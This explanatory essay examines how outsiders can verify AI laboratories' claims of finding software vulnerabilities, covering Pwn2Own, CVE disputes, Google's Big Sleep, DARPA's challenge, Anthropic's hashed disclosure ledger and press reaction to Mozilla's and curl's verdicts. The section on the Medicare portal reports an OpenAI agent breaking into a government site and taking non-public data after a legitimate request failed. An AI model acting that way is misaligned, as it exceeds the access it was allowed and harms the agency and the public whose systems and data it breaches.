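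At this stage a vendor can hardly deny the flaw, because the attack has just worked on its product in front of witnesses. It can still object that it already knew about the flaw, and the organisers may then reduce the prize. But the vendor must show evidence, which also proves that it had left users exposed. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) describes an attack on Red Hat's version of Linux that used two flaws, one of which was already known. The contestant still received $7,000.

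The prizes depend on how much an attacker could do with a flaw. In Berlin, a Firefox attack was worth up to $50,000 if it stayed inside the sandbox and up to $100,000 if it escaped. The contest paid $1,298,250 in total for 47 new flaws, according to Childs. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was among the targets.

Trend Micro is not an entirely neutral judge, because it sells security products, takes ownership of the exploits and makes the final decision on what counts as a success. But its employees are not allowed to compete, and it has less discretion in judging a live demonstration than it would with a written report.

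Pwn2Own would be a poor test of an AI laboratory's claim without some changes. Contestants can prepare for months, so the ten minutes on stage show only whether the exploit works. If Anthropic brought an exploit that Mythos Preview had written, the judges could confirm that it worked, but they would have to take Anthropic's word for how many attempts had failed and how much its engineers had helped. To check those things as well, the organisers would need to have the model build the exploit on their own computers, against a target they had revealed only that morning.

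### When the vendor and the finder cannot agree

A live attack shows that an exploit is possible, but people can still disagree about whether what it exploits counts as a vulnerability. The CVE programme has a formal procedure for such disputes. It authorises nearly 500 organisations to issue CVE identifiers, and many of them are vendors that catalogue flaws in their own products.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give these vendors a "right of first refusal". When a flaw is already public, the vendor has 72 hours to respond. If it declines or stays silent, a supervising organisation decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, has someone else issue the identifier. When the flaw is still secret and the vendor says that no vulnerability exists, the finder has to open a dispute. Publication therefore weakens the vendor's control over the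 record, much as Project Zero's deadline does.

The rules also treat vendors' admissions and denials differently, which makes sense given their incentives. When a vendor says its product has a vulnerability, other members of the programme should normally accept this. No matching rule covers denials, and an organisation that can't reach a clear decision should issue the identifier.

The CVE Program (2022) set out how to dispute a vulnerability record in a policy that it has since updated. The objector sends written reasons to the organisation responsible for the record, which acknowledges them within three business days and normally decides within five more. An objector who loses can appeal to the supervising organisation, then to the one above it. The Council of Roots may hear a last appeal, and its decision is final. If the two sides still disagree and neither can prove its point, the record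 can stay in the catalogue with a "disputed" tag and an explanation.

Few CVE records are formally disputed. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), by CVE Board member Tod Beardsley, counts 40,480 records labelled 2025. Of these, 120 still carried the "disputed" tag in January 2026, and the programme had withdrawn another 18 after a dispute. Together, these make up about one record in 300. Beardsley suggests that most records may be sound, or that the dispute procedure may be too much trouble for most people. The count excludes flaws that a vendor denied and the finder never pursued, because those have no record.

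Vendors don't always win these disputes. Minutes of the CVE Board describe a case where a vendor and a researcher's representative disagreed about a reported vulnerability, and the representative's organisation eventually published the CVE record itself. The curl team has also had to defend a refusal to issue a CVE. Stenberg, posting as bagder, wrote that the reporter had appealed to MITRE, which administers the CVE programme.

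A CVE dispute can establish that a flaw belongs in the catalogue, but the procedure has no step for asking how anyone found it. This hardly mattered for Lynn's claim, because Cisco's customers needed to know about their routers rather than his skill. An AI laboratory is also making a claim about its model's ability to find flaws, which can remain unsettled even if the vendor accepts everything the laboratory says about the flaw itself.

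### Big Sleep and SQLite

In one of the first public cases of this kind, Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google DeepMind and Project Zero, found a memory error in SQLite, a database program that runs on most phones. Google reported the error in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release.

Google announced that an AI agent had found a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, and that it believed this was the first such find by an AI agent in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw quickly, which was good evidence that it was real. But they could not confirm from the report that an AI had found it, or that no other AI had found a similar flaw earlier, so the public had to rely on Google for both claims.

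Google did publish some details that allowed a fairer judgement. It said it had given the agent recent code changes and asked it to look for similar mistakes, which is easier than searching a whole program unaided. Its researchers then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing and failed after 150 hours of processor time, but they conceded that a fuzzer built for the specific program would probably be at least as effective as the agent. Google had no commercial reason to concede this, so the concession deserves weight.

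### Planted flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, measured the ability to find flaws more directly. Its AI Cyber Challenge asked teams to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real programs, so they knew how many there were to find, which vendors never know.

In the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025, the seven teams' systems together found 54 planted flaws (86% of the total) and repaired 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37%. The rise probably reflects both better models and better harnesses, but the contest was not designed to separate their effects. DARPA also had the finalists release their systems as open-source software, so outsiders can rerun them.

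Planted flaws may not resemble real ones, which weakens this method. A person who adds a flaw to a program tends to make a recognisable mistake in a sensible place, while a real flaw may have survived for 20 years because it is hard to recognise and in an unexpected place. The teams' systems also found 18 real flaws, which DARPA passed to the maintainers. These are better evidence that the systems work on ordinary software, but nobody knows how many other real flaws the systems missed. With both kinds of evidence, the organisers can measure the share of planted flaws found and the maintainers can check that the ability extends to real code.

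### FFmpeg's complaint

In 2025 Big Sleep reported a memory error in FFmpeg's decoder for a video format from 1990s LucasArts games. FFmpeg's developers fixed it, then complained publicly that the bug affected the opening frames of a game from 1995 and called such reports "CVE slop". They objected that one of the world's richest companies was using AI to find bugs in code that volunteers had written as a hobby, and leaving the volunteers to fix those bugs under a deadline.

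Neither side denied that the flaw was real. Google's defenders argued that the game's age didn't matter, because an attacker could make a new file in the old format and send it to any service that accepts that format. That is a good argument about severity, but it doesn't address the complaint about labour from the developers, who wanted Google to send patches or money along with its reports.

Project Zero designed its 90-day deadline for companies that could fix their software but were choosing not to hurry. When such a company misses the deadline, outsiders can reasonably suspect that it has other priorities. A volunteer project may miss it because nobody had time to write a fix, and publishing the flaw then puts users at risk without exposing any dishonesty. AI makes this more common because a laboratory can report thousands of flaws at once, each with its own deadline. The deadline would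 be fairer, and missing it would be more informative, if the finder had to supply a tested patch before the 90 days began.

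## How can a laboratory's findings be checked while they are still secret?

Under coordinated disclosure, outsiders usually can't see a laboratory's strongest evidence until months after it makes its claim. Anthropic admits that public disclosures lag behind what its models can do. Schneier objects that the company refuses to release details and "just says 'trust us'".

Anthropic's partial answer is its disclosure ledger, a public list it opened on 22 May 2026. The ledger lists each secret finding as a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that Anthropic calculates from a written description of the flaw. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries.

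### How the ledger works

Anthropic uses the standard hash function SHA-3-512, which turns a text of any length into a string of 128 characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to write a second text that gives the same string.

Suppose Claude finds the caption flaw in Snapframe, the imaginary thumbnail program. A much shortened record might look like this:

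`{"bug_class":"memory error","claude_severity":"high","description":"A caption over 200 characters overwrites memory","discovered":"2026-03-02","firm_severity":null,"project":"snapframe"}`

The rules on Anthropic's dashboard then work as follows:

1. Anthropic writes the record in a fixed format, with the fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between them. Otherwise two people could type the same record slightly differently and get different hashes.
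2. It calculates the hash and lists it in the ledger with a date. Nothing in the entry mentions Snapframe.
3. Once it has reported the flaw to Snapframe's maintainers, it adds the discovery date, the status of the report and the severity ratings.
4. When the disclosure window closes, it publishes the project's name, the type of flaw and normally the record itself.
5. Anyone can download the record, calculate its hash and compare the result with the ledger.

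If Snapframe's maintainers rate the flaw low, Anthropic might be tempted to change Claude's rating from "high" to "low" before publishing. The change would be obvious because the new hash would not match the original. When an outside review firm revises its own rating, Anthropic shows the new rating next to the sealed one.

An attacker who suspected Snapframe could try to guess a record as short as the one above and test each guess against the ledger. This wouldn't work with the real records, because they also contain a technical description, steps for reproducing the flaw and a hash of the file that demonstrates it.

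### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that Anthropic had written the record by the time the hash was made public and has not changed it since, but not when the model found the flaw. In May, Anthropic wrote that the hashes could prove a finding's "existence and commitment date". By November, it promised only that people could check the published details against the hashes. It also warned that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash.

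The date on a ledger entry doesn't show when the entry became public, because Anthropic has updated the ledger in large batches. Garrity counted only two by early September, so an entry dated June might have been published months later. He also found 18 published findings that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Claude may well have found these flaws before the patches came out, but an outsider can't rule out that it learned of them from the patches. There is no sign that Anthropic backdated anything. It could easily remove the doubt by posting each hash to an independently run public log on the day it calculates it.

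A matching hash is also no evidence that the flaw is real, serious or new, because anyone can hash a false statement. Outsiders can start checking those things only once the record is public.

The ledger is least useful for checking the claim that the model worked without much human help. The fields Anthropic lists for each record include the code version and the flaw's location, but not the model, the prompt, the cost or the number of failed attempts. The May dashboard covered only Mythos Preview, but the November one combines it with other Claude models. So a reader can confirm everything in a record and still not know whether Mythos Preview found the flaw.

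A laboratory could also publish hashes for many findings and reveal only the ones that proved correct. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash, even when it withdraws the finding. But if it withdraws a finding before publishing the record, outsiders see only the hash, the date and the word "withdrawn". They cannot tell whether the finding was wrong, someone else already knew about the flaw, or Anthropic edited the record and entered it again under a new hash. These explanations have very different implications for the model's ability.

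Anthropic also chooses what enters the ledger, listing only findings that it has reported or plans to report. The ledger covers Anthropic's searches of open-source software, not the more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity flaws that Anthropic says its Glasswing partners found in their own products by May. The public depends on those partners, who signed confidentiality terms, for information about these flaws.

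### How long do the details stay secret?

Anthropic can extend its current 90-day deadline by 14 days if the maintainer is making progress. Once there is a patch, it generally waits another 45 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install it. For flaws it reports from January 2027, this wait shortens to 30 days. If a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator and still publish on schedule.

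Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, complained in June that the policy contradicted itself. One sentence promised details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever came first, while another said that Anthropic would wait 45 days after the patch. Anthropic probably means that it will announce the flaw first and give the full technical details later. The new version has the same ambiguity, though, and outsiders need to know which date applies to tell whether an entry is overdue. Garrity counted ten findings that were still secret in June after more than 90 days.

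The delay can be much longer than any of these deadlines. Suppose Claude finds the Snapframe flaw on 2 March, a human reviewer gets to it in late May, Anthropic reports it on 1 June and the maintainers release a patch on 1 August. The full details would come out on 15 September, more than six months after Claude found the flaw. The new rules would bring that date forward by only 15 days. They would not shorten the three months before the report, because the deadlines apply only to flaws that Anthropic has reported.

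Most of Anthropic's findings are still at that early stage. In October, Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was "bottlenecked" by the number of people available to check them.

### From candidates to patches

Anthropic's dashboard tracks the findings from discovery to repair. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it.

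| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic had reported more than three times as many findings by November as by May, but the number of unreported candidates grew from about 21,400 to about 32,900. Part of the increase may come from the other Claude models, which the May figures leave out. The share of reports that maintainers had answered fell from 91% to 71%, while the share they had patched rose from 6% to 12%.

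The outside firms had confirmed only 1,862 of the 5,087 reported findings. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, without that check, and warns that they may include false positives. In May it said maintainers had asked for such reports, but the November text no longer limits them to maintainers who asked. Projects can also join Anthropic's scanning service, which sends them reports that no human has reviewed, according to its *OSS Scanner* (2026).

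The firms had judged 6,009 findings to be real by November, far more than the 1,862 that Anthropic passed on to maintainers by this route. Some of the difference is flaws that somebody had already reported, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

Some totals on the dashboard fell in November. Anthropic says it stopped counting many reports that duplicated its other reports, and some that it had withdrawn. The drop was probably large. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Anthropic said in October that it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified reports. A few weeks later, the dashboard showed 3,225. If the two figures measure the same thing, maintainers had received well over a thousand reports of flaws that Anthropic had already sent them.

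The dashboard has its own hash, which anyone can use to check its figures against a data file. This lets readers detect later changes to the numbers, but it would not have revealed the duplicates, because the data file contained them too.

### Why VulnCheck counts 217 fixes

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has audited the ledger three times. In November he sorted the 7,349 entries by status:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
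|---|---|
| Reported, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

He compared the 217 fixes with the 37,966 candidates and called the result a "staggering failure". Anthropic's figure on the same day was 629 patches, nearly three times as many.

The reported and fixed entries in Garrity's table add up to 5,083, almost exactly the 5,087 reports on the dashboard, so the two counts cover the same findings. About 412 of the patched findings must therefore be among the 4,866 that the ledger lists only as reported. The most likely reason is that Anthropic does not mark a finding as fixed until it publishes the details, which it normally does some time after a patch to protect users.

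That can't be the whole explanation, because the dashboard already showed 421 patches when Garrity looked at it in early September, about 55 days before the November update. The usual 45-day wait should have ended for all of them, yet the ledger marked only 217 as fixed. Anthropic may have extended the wait in some cases, since its policy allows exceptions, but the ledger also seems to be behind. Garrity had found other mismatches in September. For example, the main ledger contained 82 CVEs, while Anthropic's separate list had 70.

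The number of patches may also be too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. Anthropic has to look for these silent fixes itself, with Claude's help. It gave silent fixes as one of three reasons for the low total in May. The others were that most reports were still within the 90-day window and that maintainers had more reports than they could handle. The window is now a weaker explanation, because by November the 90 days had run out for everything Anthropic reported before August.

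Some of Garrity's criticisms are mistaken. He writes that only 15 more findings were fixed between September and November, but that is the change in the ledger's "fixed" label, and the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 over the same period. He also treats the duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic was withholding them. Anthropic, however, defines a duplicate in the ledger as the same bug as another of its own findings, and lists flaws that outsiders already knew about as "withdrawn".

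Duplicates make up 23% of the ledger, which suggests that Anthropic was bad at noticing when Claude had found the same bug twice. People have examined few of the 37,966 candidates, so those probably contain many more duplicates.

VulnCheck describes all 7,349 entries as "made public", though most contain little more than a hash and some severity ratings. Poireault wrongly describes the 5,276 entries that are neither duplicates nor withdrawn as validated vulnerabilities, since most of them came from direct reports that no outside firm had checked.

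VulnCheck has a commercial interest in these arguments. It sells data on vulnerabilities and which ones attackers are using, and Garrity's posts in June and September end by inviting readers to book a demonstration. Customers who distrust Anthropic's numbers, or who believe most new flaws can wait, have more reason to buy that data. But Garrity is counting entries on a public page, so his interest matters less than if his evidence were private, and he accepts that AI is useful for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when his article came out.

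The figure of 629 is the better measure of how many reports led to a repair, while 217 is closer to the number of findings an outsider can examine in full. Neither is a good measure of how many real flaws Claude found, because both depend on how fast people work.

### Opening a sample early

The ledger could support a stronger check than Anthropic has used it for so far. An outside body could pick 50 entries at random and ask to see their records in confidence. It would calculate each record's hash first, so Anthropic could not replace a weak finding with a better one, and would then test whether the flaws were real. If 45 of the 50 were real, the share of real flaws in the whole ledger would probably be between 78% and 97%. This estimate would not cover the 30,000 or so candidates that have no entry.

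Maintainers could also announce, without giving details, that a particular hash corresponds to a real, high-severity flaw in their software, if Anthropic sent them the sealed record with each report. Anthropic currently publishes the maintainers' ratings itself. Attackers would learn from the announcement that the project has an unfixed flaw, but Google's Project Zero already accepts that risk when it names a vendor within about a week of reporting a flaw to it.

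### The Medicare portal

All of this assumes that the laboratory tells somebody. On 19 June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what happened next.

The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then hacked into the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said this happened while it was training an internal model without the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

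OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. The company told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff knew. The warning went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat unread for nearly 36 hours. The agency then began its own tests and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. OpenAI later apologised.

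Services Australia needed five days to check the flaw, but nearly twelve weeks had passed before it learned of the flaw. It was also less able to check the rest of OpenAI's account. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. Services Australia could look for traces in whatever logs it had kept since June, but OpenAI held the record of what its agent had done. OpenAI offered to share supporting evidence.

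A ledger like Anthropic's would not have shortened the wait. If OpenAI had published a hash of its internal report on 12 August, people could have proved later that OpenAI knew by then, but nobody at Services Australia would have had any reason to look at the hash. Likewise, the maintainers of the software affected by the 193 unreported entries in Anthropic's ledger can't confirm, dispute or fix those flaws until Anthropic writes to them.

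## Does a vendor's confirmation change what the public believes?

Mozilla published its verdict on Mythos Preview on 21 April 2026, after people had argued about the model for two weeks with very little information. Nobody seems to have polled the public before and after the verdict, so the best evidence of its effect is what journalists and commentators wrote. They are a small and unrepresentative group, but many other people rely on them to judge such claims.

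### Before Mozilla's post

Some writers accepted Anthropic's account at once. The programmer Willison (2026) published *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* on the day of the announcement. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* also took the danger seriously, and its author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

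Others suspected a sales pitch. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus bet that the danger was "probably not as bad as they say". He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who didn't doubt some of the results but complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model or tell what role humans had played. Marcus's *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, published the day after the announcement, pointed out that the Firefox test had left out the browser's sandbox. He wrote that he felt "we were played".

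Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, also found it hard to judge a private model, so he relied on a benchmark on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. He called the difference solid incremental progress. Anthropic's supporters could have used the same scores to say that Mythos Preview failed about half as often.

Bruce Schneier held a mixed view from the start. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), he called the launch "very much a PR play", but he also wrote that such models build effective exploits without human involvement and that the people who were panicking were right about the problem.

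Even critics left out qualifications. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, which Schneier wrote with David Lie, calls for independent audits and data on false alarms. But it credits Mythos Preview with 181 "usable attacks" on Firefox without mentioning the missing sandbox, which Marcus had pointed out more than a week earlier. Anthropic had claimed thousands of flaws, "including some" in every major operating system and browser. Schneier and Lie reported this as thousands of flaws across all of them, and a reader objected in the comments.

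Four days before Mozilla released Firefox 150, another reader of that essay wrote that he saw no flood of critical fixes, and therefore no evidence for Anthropic's claims.

### After Mozilla's post

The coverage became noticeably warmer. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) described two weeks of debate about whether Anthropic was just building hype, and said that Mozilla had added "important data". *Mozilla says it patched 271 Firefox vulnerabilities thanks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, a summary on the news site AInauten, also began with the earlier scepticism, but then said there was "something encouraging about hearing the benefits from a third party". So at least some journalists treated Mozilla as an independent source, though Mozilla had described the work as part of a continuing collaboration with Anthropic.

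On 29 April Schneier called 271 "an extraordinary number" and agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can deliver fixes to users quickly. He had already written on 13 April that AI gave defenders an advantage for the time being, because finding a flaw is easier than finding and exploiting it. Mozilla's post therefore changed his mind less than it might seem, though it gave him a good example of what he already believed.

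Schneier and Ars Technica both called the 271 bugs "zero-days" in their headlines. The word usually means a flaw the vendor doesn't know about and so has had no days to fix, but many people use it for flaws attackers are already exploiting. Mozilla had encouraged the word by titling its post *The zero-days are numbered*. One of Schneier's readers objected that most of the 271 were not zero-days. Another, perhaps joking, wanted the programmers responsible fired and blacklisted on suspicion of sabotage.

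Mozilla could have prevented some of this confusion. As Ars Technica noted, the announcement gave no details of severity. By the time Mozilla published its ratings, the number had been in the headlines for about two weeks.

The missing details also led careful readers to underestimate the result, even though they checked the official advisory, as sceptical readers should. SecurityWeek had inferred from the advisory's three credits that many of the 271 were minor. One of Schneier's readers made the same check in early May and concluded that the advisory looked "a bit different" from the press release.

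The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* included Mozilla's reservation about elite human researchers, then added that no human team could have found 271 bugs so fast. The second claim is plausible, but Mozilla hadn't tested it.

### After Stenberg's post

Stenberg's verdict of 11 May was much less favourable. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) limited his criticism by adding that he could "only tell and comment on what it found here". SecurityWeek quoted his conclusion at length but stopped just before that remark. Its article balanced this with the argument that curl was unusually well tested.

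The story became simpler as it spread. Security Affairs' *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw in curl* contrasted the result of one scan with the model's whole reputation. It also attributed the phrase "dangerously good" to Anthropic, "in the company's own words", though the quotation may have come from Stenberg's post, where the phrase is his paraphrase of Anthropic's position. In South Korea, Hwang, a reporter for Digital Today, opened by reporting that some people considered Mythos weaker than its reputation. Hwang was summarising SecurityWeek's summary of Stenberg's post, which itself summarised a report that someone else had produced with the model.

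Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that "countless people" had responded in the model's defence by repeating that curl is one of the most scrutinised programs there is. After Mozilla's post, some doubters had made the opposite argument about Firefox. One of Schneier's readers took the 271 bugs as a sign of poor code and shallow reviews, and wondered whether an ordinary audit would have found as many.

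Both arguments rest on the fact that the number of bugs found depends on how many were there. But people seem to have used this fact mainly against the verdict they disliked. Anyone who discounts curl's result because its code was so clean should also discount Firefox's result because its code had more bugs left to find.

Neither verdict visibly moved Marcus. In June, after Anthropic released a model of the same class with safeguards, he accused the company in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* of a routine of "scare, hype, release", and mentioned neither Mozilla nor curl. He had some reason to leave them out, because his complaint was about how dangerous the model was, and neither vendor had tested that. But the release was weak evidence for his accusation, because a company that says a model is too dangerous to release without safeguards doesn't contradict itself by later releasing one with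 them.

By 8 June, Schneier had become more critical and denied that Mythos was better than other models. He also thought there was "something fishy" about Anthropic's data because maintainers had patched so few of the flaws, though Anthropic had given ordinary reasons for this in the update he was discussing. His April praise for Mozilla's result doesn't conflict with his June view, since a model can find 271 real bugs without being better than its rivals.

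### How Anthropic used the vendors' statements

In its 22 May update, Anthropic put the vendors' results under the heading "Evidence from our partners and external testers". It wrote that Mozilla had found over ten times more vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 than it had with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148.

Both counts are accurate, but the comparison is misleading because the two searches used different setups. Mozilla had credited better harnesses as well as better models. Anthropic left out the harness, so a reader would naturally credit the whole increase to the model. Anthropic also left out the severity ratings and Mozilla's remark about elite human researchers.

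Anthropic was similarly selective with XBOW. It quoted XBOW's praise for Mythos Preview's "absolutely unprecedented precision" on a "token-for-token basis" but left out XBOW's finding that the model was not the best choice at equal cost. Other evidence in the update came from unnamed partners. Several had reportedly told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times faster, a claim that nobody outside can check.

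Anthropic's quoting of Mozilla's statement doesn't make it less true. Mozilla had published it on its own website a month earlier and had since made twelve of the bug reports public. But people who saw the result only in Anthropic's update got the number without the conditions, and people who saw it in both places may have counted one piece of evidence twice. Vendors have also seen that Anthropic will repeat their praise and leave out an unfavourable verdict like curl's, which may encourage those that want publicity or continued access to give favourable ones.

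Anthropic could easily have protected the vendors' credibility by quoting each one's main reservation next to its main result, and by including curl. These changes would have made the update slightly less impressive but much more convincing.

### Do people trust a source that speaks against its own interest?

A vendor that confirms flaws in its product is speaking against its own interest, and some experimental evidence suggests that people find such statements persuasive. Adam Berinsky's *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017) studied the false rumour that the 2010 US health care reform would create "death panels" to decide whether patients deserved care. Participants read about the rumour, some with a rebuttal. A rebuttal from a Republican, whose party opposed the reform, was particularly effective, and it worked regardless of participants' own politics.

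Berinsky also found that merely repeating the rumour made people more likely to believe it. If that applies here, an article that corrects the phrase "271 zero-days" may also help spread it.

People are less good at discounting a source that speaks in its own interest, even when they know about that interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not correct for it enough. So disclosing that a vendor received free access to a model may help readers less than one would hope.

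Most evidence on audits of AI is about what people say they would do. For *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. Three quarters said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if assurance mechanisms, such as independent ethical review and certification, were in place. The question was hypothetical and combined several mechanisms. It also concerned trust in AI systems generally, rather than belief in a laboratory's claim that its model is good at hacking.

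None of these studies tested a software vendor's confirmation, and no other experiment seems to have done so, so they apply to Mozilla only indirectly. Berinsky's result suggests that people would believe Mozilla about its own bugs. It gives no reason to believe Mozilla about the model's quality, because Mozilla lost nothing by praising it. The danger is that readers will trust the praise because they trust the admission, especially when both appear in the same post.

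### Which beliefs should have changed?

More trust in Anthropic is an improvement only if people trust the right statements. The table shows roughly how much a reasonable reader's belief in each part of the hacking claim should have changed after the two verdicts.

| Statement | After Mozilla's verdict | After curl's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The flaws are real | Much more confident, for Firefox | Slightly less confident, since the team rejected four of five as vulnerabilities |
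| They are serious | More confident, though Mozilla rarely tests whether a flaw is exploitable | Less confident, for curl |
| The model needs little human help | Hardly any change, since engineers spent weeks on the harness | Hardly any change, since a person directed the scan |
| It is better or cheaper than earlier tools | Slightly more confident | Slightly less confident |
| It is dangerous in attackers' hands | Slightly more confident | Hardly any change |

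The writers who handled this best separated Mozilla's confirmation of the bugs from claims about Mythos's ability. Schneier called Mozilla's number extraordinary but denied that Mythos was better than other models, though he had too little data to be so sure of that. SecurityWeek, by contrast, wrote in May that the Firefox findings "prove Mythos to be highly efficient". Mozilla had confirmed the bugs but had not published what the search cost, so outsiders could not judge its efficiency.

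A vendor's verdict also may not apply to other software. Schneier and Lie argue that language models do best on code that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and popular open-source projects. If so, results from Mozilla and curl are a poor guide to how the model would perform on the software in a medical device or a power station. They add that an attacker who knew such a system well might make up for the model's weakness, so a poor result from the model alone wouldn't be very reassuring.

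Researchers could test how people respond fairly easily by showing all participants Anthropic's April announcement and then randomly dividing them into four groups. The first group would read nothing more, the second would read Mozilla's post, the third Anthropic's later summary of Mozilla's result, and the fourth Stenberg's post. All participants would then say whether they believed each of the five statements. With about 400 people in each group, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points between two groups.

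If Mozilla's post raised belief that the flaws were real but barely changed the other four answers, vendors' confirmations would be informing people well. If it raised all five answers equally, readers would be treating a bug count as a general endorsement of Anthropic. Comparing the two groups that read about Mozilla would also show whether people trust a vendor less when the laboratory reports its verdict.
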